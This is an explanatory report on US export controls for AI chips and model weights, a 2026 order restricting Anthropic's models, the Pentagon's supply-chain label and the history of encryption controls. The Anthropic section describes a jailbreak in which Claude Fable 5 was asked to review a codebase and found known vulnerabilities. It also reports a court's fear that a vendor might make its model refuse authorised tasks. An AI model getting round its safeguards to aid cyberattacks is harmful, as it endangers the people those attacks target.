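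## Export control lists for chips and model weights

American export rules classify AI chips mainly by hardware measurements. A company can therefore rarely change a chip's classification by changing what it claims about the product, though this sometimes keeps a chatbot out of the medical device category. Chip companies have instead designed chips that fall just below the limits.

### How an item gets its code

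An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) has five characters. In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, the "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for equipment. In other codes, a D in place of the A stands for software, and an E for technology, roughly the know-how for making or using an item. The exporter chooses a code by comparing its product's specifications with the entries on the Commerce Department's list. The exporter can be liable for a wrong code even if the manufacturer supplied it.

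The code doesn't settle whether a sale needs a licence, because the rules also depend on the destination, the user and the use.

| What matters | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | A chip below every limit in 3A090 needs no licence under that entry |
| Destination | An advanced chip needs a licence to go to a Malaysian company, but usually not to a German one |
| User | The same chip needs a licence if the buyer is a Chinese company's office in Germany |
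| Use | It also needs one if the exporter knows that a data centre will use it to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced the rules on Malaysia and on data centres. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get without one. In September 2025 it extended some of these restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary may be able to buy goods that its parent can't.

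### Why the United States acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Many American dual-use codes come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. For example, its entry 3.A.1 for electronic components becomes 3A001 on both the American and EU lists, so exporters in different member states work from similar categories.

The United States added entry 3A090 to its control list on its own. It would have struggled to get the entry through Wassenaar, where Russia could have blocked it. Wassenaar's members also agreed at its founding in 1996 that the arrangement would not target any state or group of states, but the American chip rules openly target China. BIS gives "regional stability" as the reason for these controls.

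Wassenaar's existing test for powerful computers was also a poor fit for AI chips. It counts calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind used in weather forecasting and weapons simulation. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip that is excellent for AI can still get a mediocre score on the test.

The United States could write its own rule quickly, but other countries had no duty to follow it, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. BIS therefore uses a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends American controls to chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of chip-making machines under their own laws, after pressure from the United States.

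### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 uses two measurements:

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, specifies 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its A100. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the main limit of 4,800. The chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP, so Nvidia can't lower the figure by quoting its 8-bit speed instead. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

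The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the limits. A chip is in the category if it meets any one row.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

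The performance density threshold is meant to stop companies from selling powerful chips in smaller pieces. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496 but the same density, so 3A090.a would still cover it.

The H20 falls below these limits. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 line, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9. A chip with the same performance but an area smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density above 3.2 and fall under 3A090.b. Nvidia kept the H20 out of that category partly by making the chip very large for its modest performance.

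One licence exception still depends partly on how a chip is marketed. As BIS worded it in January 2025, the exception covers some chips in 3A090.a if their maker doesn't design or market them for data centres, which could include a powerful gaming card. Before sending such a card to China, the exporter must notify BIS and supply a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker presents it.

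The measurements also depend on the chip's designer reporting them truthfully. A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know what a customer's design can do. BIS therefore added a presumption in a due diligence rule of January 2025, the same month as the AI Diffusion Rule (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Certain advanced chips count as 3A090.a data centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, or the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

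### Chips designed to fit under the rule

Under the original limits, set in October 2022, a chip was in the category only if it reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast connections matter because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once.

The A100 met both conditions, with a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400. It then made the H800, a version of its much more powerful H100 that was also limited to 400.

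| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not on sale yet | Not controlled |

The slower connections were a handicap, but engineers could partly work around them. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced a performance density measure, which brought the A800 and H800 into the category after Chinese companies had been able to buy them for about a year.

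Nvidia next responded with the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H800 but has faster memory than the standard H100. The faster memory makes it more useful than its TPP suggests, because a chip running a trained model often spends more time fetching data than calculating. In December 2024 BIS created a separate category for high-bandwidth memory, but the category did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20. A Chinese company could therefore buy the memory as part of an H20 when it might not have been able to buy it separately.

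Nvidia followed the published rule, so it would be unfair to call these chips evasion. If a limit is in the right place, the government is content to see chips just below it sold. The A800 was a problem because BIS had treated connection speed as essential and Nvidia showed that it wasn't. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would control it the next day. Her threat might discourage redesigns, but it also removes much of the certainty that makes numerical limits attractive to companies.

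### Selling chips to China now

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 without changing 3A090. It told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence for China. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

In January 2026 BIS began to review applications for some more powerful chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Exporters must meet conditions, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on the volume sent to China.

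The H200 is still in 3A090.a, but a Chinese company's chance of getting one is very different now. BIS can loosen or tighten a control this way without changing the category, and anyone who reads only the list would miss it. The use of memory bandwidth as a limit also suggests that BIS had learned from the H20.

Under the November 2026 rule, exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer's office is. The rule also extended the licence requirement to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. American companies' operations in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

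### A category for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of advanced AI models. The E means that BIS classified weights as technology, although most people would probably call them part of the software.

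The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that weights are the part of a model most worth controlling. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or others can work it out, but without trained weights the model produces nonsense. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. BIS worried that a terrorist group with one copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass them on.

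The category covered models with unpublished weights if their training took 10²⁶ or more operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. It left out smaller models because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers had similar ones, so a control would have achieved little. BIS expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

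Suppose an American developer had trained such a model and kept its weights private. It could have sent them to a company based in any of 18 allied countries or territories, such as Britain or Japan, under a licence exception with security conditions. If a Brazilian bank had wanted its own copy, BIS would have presumed against granting a licence. But the bank could have used the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on ordinary online access.

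The rule would also have applied to the weights of models that companies outside the United States trained above the threshold on chips subject to American controls. Since most large developers use such chips, the United States would have claimed authority over much of the world's frontier AI.

### Leaving open weights out

BIS did not control open weights, which anyone can download. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Small companies can adapt open models to specialised tasks, and independent researchers can study their dangers and develop defences.

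The exclusion applied an old principle of export law, that the rules generally don't cover information that is already published. As a result, the developer in the example would have needed a licence to give its weights to one Brazilian bank, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

Publishing a model could also have removed export controls from other companies' closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have dropped out of the controlled category without being altered. The exclusion was logical, because a spy has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. It also meant that a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by releasing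 a strong open model.

Companies that adapted open models could also add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of their own training, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher, without bringing the result into the category. Exporters could determine themselves whether an exclusion applied or ask BIS to decide.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This seems fair for early 2025, when few if any models would have been in the category. But BIS had aimed the rule at models that developers were about to train, and several companies would soon have had to deal with it.

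### Renting chips instead of buying them

In 2009 and again in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not lawfully buy by renting them in another country.

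The AI Diffusion Rule addressed chip rental through the weights of the trained model. Renting a chip might not be an export, but sending the weights to a foreign customer could be. BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter should look into, for cloud companies that helped train a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the allied group. In such cases, BIS would assume a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country without a licence, and the cloud company might then have aided a violation.

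National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* calls this a presumption that effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese AI developers. BIS used slightly softer wording, telling the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to apply. The difference would have been slight for a Chinese customer, since BIS would probably have refused the licence.

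On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested the rule. At the same time, BIS issued guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the gap for cloud computing appeared to have reopened, according to National Law Review.

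The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months. As with the FDA's enforcement discretion for wellness products, this left companies uncertain. Morrison Foerster points out that some parts of the rule had only codified earlier BIS guidance, so it was unclear whether those parts still applied.

The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips and one licence exception for manufacturing. The control list now has no entry specifically for the weights of advanced AI models. Sending weights abroad can still be illegal because of the destination, the user or the use, and the government can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

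BIS closed part of the cloud gap in the same rule by controlling the chips instead of the weights. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 Nvidia H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A data centre that later starts providing that much can also need a licence, and one that already does must get a licence within 90 days. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

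This limit is quite strict. A cluster of that size running at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it could not practically train a model above the old 4E091 threshold. But companies may try to stay below the limit by spreading work across several data centres. BIS adds centres together only if their operators have linked them to work as one, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers.

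The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users. Online shops and social media companies need a lot of computing power for this, but the same chips can also train language models. The exemption will be hard to police unless data centres check what their customers run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it. The new name does not by itself add chips to the category.

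### Whether governments can control weights like goods

Model weights should not be left uncontrolled merely because they are not physical objects. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and technology. A missile blueprint is also just information. Weights arguably deserve more caution than a blueprint, since a thief would need a factory to use the blueprint but only enough chips to run the weights.

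The better objection to export controls on model weights is that weights can be copied. An exporter can count the chips in a shipment, and an inspector can visit the data centre that bought them, but the owner of a model may never notice that someone has copied its weights. A licence requirement also does little to stop theft. BIS tried to address this by making good security a condition for sending weights abroad, which was probably the most useful part of 4E091. But the control applied only to exports, so it did not require developers to protect weights that stayed in the United States.

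Open weights are much harder to control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only when applied at the right points in the supply chain. An article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be porous and would damage American innovation and influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to match.

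Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, by contrast, argues that government safety reviews mean little unless the government can also ban models that fail them, including open ones. The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

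Peng is right about weights that are already public, but the objection is weaker before publication, when one company usually holds the weights and a government can find that company. The United States could require its own developers to get approval before they release a very capable model. It can't easily stop a developer in China from releasing one, and that limit has become more important since 2025.

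On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). BIS had excluded open weights from its controls partly because open models were well behind. As that gap narrows, open models become more dangerous, but a purely American control on them also achieves less, because users can download a Chinese model instead. Chip controls partly avoid this problem, because chips can't be downloaded and a developer needs thousands of them to train a model like K3.

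A control on publishing model weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, a question that also arose over encryption code in the 1990s. He argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way. In other settings, such as film licensing, American courts have required censors to decide quickly and give people prompt access to a judge. Export control law would have to change to meet that standard, because Congress has exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review.

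## Government orders that classify one company's models

The US Commerce Department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence to export a product that is not on any control list. The letter puts that company's product in a restricted category, while a competitor's equivalent product can stay outside it.

### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the US export regulations restricts exports based on who will use them or for what purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't list every risky buyer in advance, so the rules let it tell a company, privately and in writing, that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement comes from the letter, so BIS doesn't have to change the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), publish a rule or persuade other countries to agree.

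According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The department does not publish them, though it often follows them with a public rule.

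If BIS learns that a Chinese factory linked to a weapons programme is about to receive an American machine, it can stop the shipment with a letter to the seller before anyone has drafted a rule. But another American company that received no letter might keep selling similar machines to the same factory, unaware of the problem. The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 chip was broader because it covered sales to a whole country.

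### Exports that never leave the country

An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an American chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California has exported them to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

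An employer can manage this because it knows its engineers' nationalities and can keep some engineers away from certain files. A company that offers a chatbot to the public generally doesn't know its users' nationalities.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both had the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 to a limited group with fewer.

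An Amazon researcher then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. American users could still use Anthropic's older models.

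Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards thus became available again first, which makes some sense because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

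Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had added filters to Fable 5 that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. The filters also caught some ordinary coding and debugging requests, which Anthropic sent to an older model. The company promised to give the government access to future models before release and to share information about jailbreaks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

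### The reasons each side gave

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). The administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warnings about jailbreaks.

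In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government's concern to be one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that recalling a model over a jailbreak like this would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

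Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with other models, because restricting one product protects very little if several others can do the same thing. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and it conceded that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. Even a narrow jailbreak might reasonably have made officials wonder what else they would find. Officials could have settled part of the dispute by publishing their own tests, but they do not appear to have done so.

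Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. When a member asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the office that does such work.

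Kessler also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue an is-informed letter.

That may be right about is-informed letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress pointed out in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that this section has its own interagency and public notice process. They asked whether Lutnick had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it, questions that Kessler's reported answer does not resolve.

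### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and users only sent prompts and received replies. For the June order to be lawful, the government probably had to show that this exchange releases the model to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

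Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that companies have long relied on BIS's earlier opinions that remote access is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The law firm infers from the bill that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

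The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. This is a serious argument, since the technique worked for s1. But Harvard Law Review points out that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. The argument would also support a limit on bulk querying better than a ban on asking a single question.

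The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This could justify requiring a licence for some kinds of answers. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

The order also went further than the regulation it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to a Canadian teacher planning a lesson. An order limited to those countries would have fitted the regulation better, though Anthropic might still have had to shut the models down because it could not reliably tell who its users were.

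Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The government could therefore try the same legal theory again without a judge having ruled on it.

### The supply-chain-risk label

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department's early 2026 decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation limits what the department and its contractors may buy, while an export control limits whom a company may supply.

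The dispute was about Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. Both acted on social media without citing a law (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026).

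Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors may not use Claude for department work either, but the label doesn't stop them from using it for other customers.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
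|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the label on 26 March | Refused to pause the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin decided the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse national security tasks the department considered authorised.

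The Washington case depended on the definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 defines this as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority disagreed and took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so it judged the risk by "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

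Henderson's reading seems more natural, since "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malice. The majority has a practical point, because a commander whose software stops working during an operation cares little about the supplier's motives. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying from another supplier. The label also makes the department's contractors stop using Claude for defence work.

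The tech industry association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other technology companies that work with the military. On the majority's reading, a company could apparently get the label for enforcing restrictions it had openly written into its contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since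 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The section 4713 label stands until the court acts.

### Whether this amounts to a licensing system

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for testing new models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

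Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework and the June letter together amount to a licensing system anyway. In August, he wrote in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step creates a licence requirement, but that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will hardly feel free to refuse a request. He makes the argument more briefly in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, where he also asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

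His main evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said it was "at the request of the US government." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

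The case shows that the government could delay a major release without issuing any order. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, but it may also have wanted good relations with a large customer or shared some of the concern. Conner's explanation became more convincing in July. A congressman asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward voluntarily, and Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

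Criticism has also come from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cites the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its earlier description of the executive order as a de facto preapproval regime. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. The same report, citing two people familiar with the matter, said the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new models first.

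"Licensing system" seems a fair description of the pressure on the largest developers in the summer of 2026, though two models are not much evidence of a permanent system. In some respects a formal licence would be better for companies, because an applicant would normally know what to submit and could rely on the licence once it was granted. Anthropic had only Lutnick's word that the controls were gone, and OpenAI had informal approval.

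The test is also secret. A developer can't check its model against the classified benchmark of cyber abilities that the executive order requires, though it can calculate whether the model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, according to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

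### Speed or published criteria

Officials sometimes need to act faster than they can write a rule. If someone discovered that a popular model would write working attacks on hospital networks, a public consultation could take months and would reveal to criminals which model to use. The June letter took effect the same day. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

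A developer that doesn't know the standard can't design its safeguards to meet it. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had tested every model against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Without answers, nobody outside the government can tell whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous or was singled out because someone had complained about it.

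Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI had no such dispute. Lin's later finding of retaliation makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, although it concerned the supply-chain label, not the export letter.

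Mayer Brown suggests a more public method. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no permanent entry yet. The control would apply to every model with those features, and developers could tell whether their models were covered.

BIS could still send a letter in an emergency. Within perhaps 30 days, Congress could require the agency to publish which capability concerned it and how it had tested for that capability, even if it had lifted the order by then. BIS could keep the details of a particular jailbreak secret. Congress would also have to give companies a practical way to challenge a letter in court.

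## What counts as a weapon

The US government used export law to restrict software long before its order to Anthropic. In the early 1990s, it classified strong encryption as a weapon. Such encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was on the US Munitions List along with tanks and missiles, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence from the State Department.

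### Encryption as a munition

Armies and spies depend on secret communications, and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign ones. But by the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too. From 1992 the State Department let companies export mass-market programs fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, which in effect meant encryption that the government could break. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

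In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped it in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program online counts as exporting it.

Whether code counted as a munition could depend on its medium. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but that a disk containing the same code was a munition. MIT Press later published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan back into a computer.

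Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that programmers express ideas in source code, so the government was making him ask permission to speak. The government replied that it controlled the code because of its function, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in 1999, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a judge. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding appeal ruling on whether export licensing of code is constitutional.

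### What the 1996 transfer changed

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use control list. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The larger relaxation came in January 2000 and left encryption on the dual-use list.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer | After January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Munitions | Dual-use | Dual-use |
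| Agency | State Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Selling strong encryption to a foreign company | Licence | Usually a licence | No licence after a one-time review, except for embargoed countries |
| Posting free source code online | Licence | Licence | Notify the government |

For Bernstein, the transfer changed only the department he had to apply to. He still needed a licence, because Clinton had ruled out the usual exemption for published software, and in 1997 Patel found the same constitutional fault in the Commerce Department's rules. Companies gained a little more, because they could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. But a new rule introduced with the transfer allowed this, and the State Department could have adopted a similar one under the old category, as it had for 40-bit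 keys.

The new category may still have made it easier to relax the export rules in 2000, since the Commerce Department is supposed to promote exports and already had a system of licence exceptions. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because foreign companies were selling strong encryption by then, online shops needed it, and the government risked losing Bernstein's case. These pressures might have led officials to relax the rules whichever list encryption was on.

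### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Calling encryption a weapon was always hard to justify, because encryption can't hurt anyone by itself. A missile is clearly a weapon, and the dispute in that case is over which weapons are autonomous. Three definitions of an autonomous weapon matter most.

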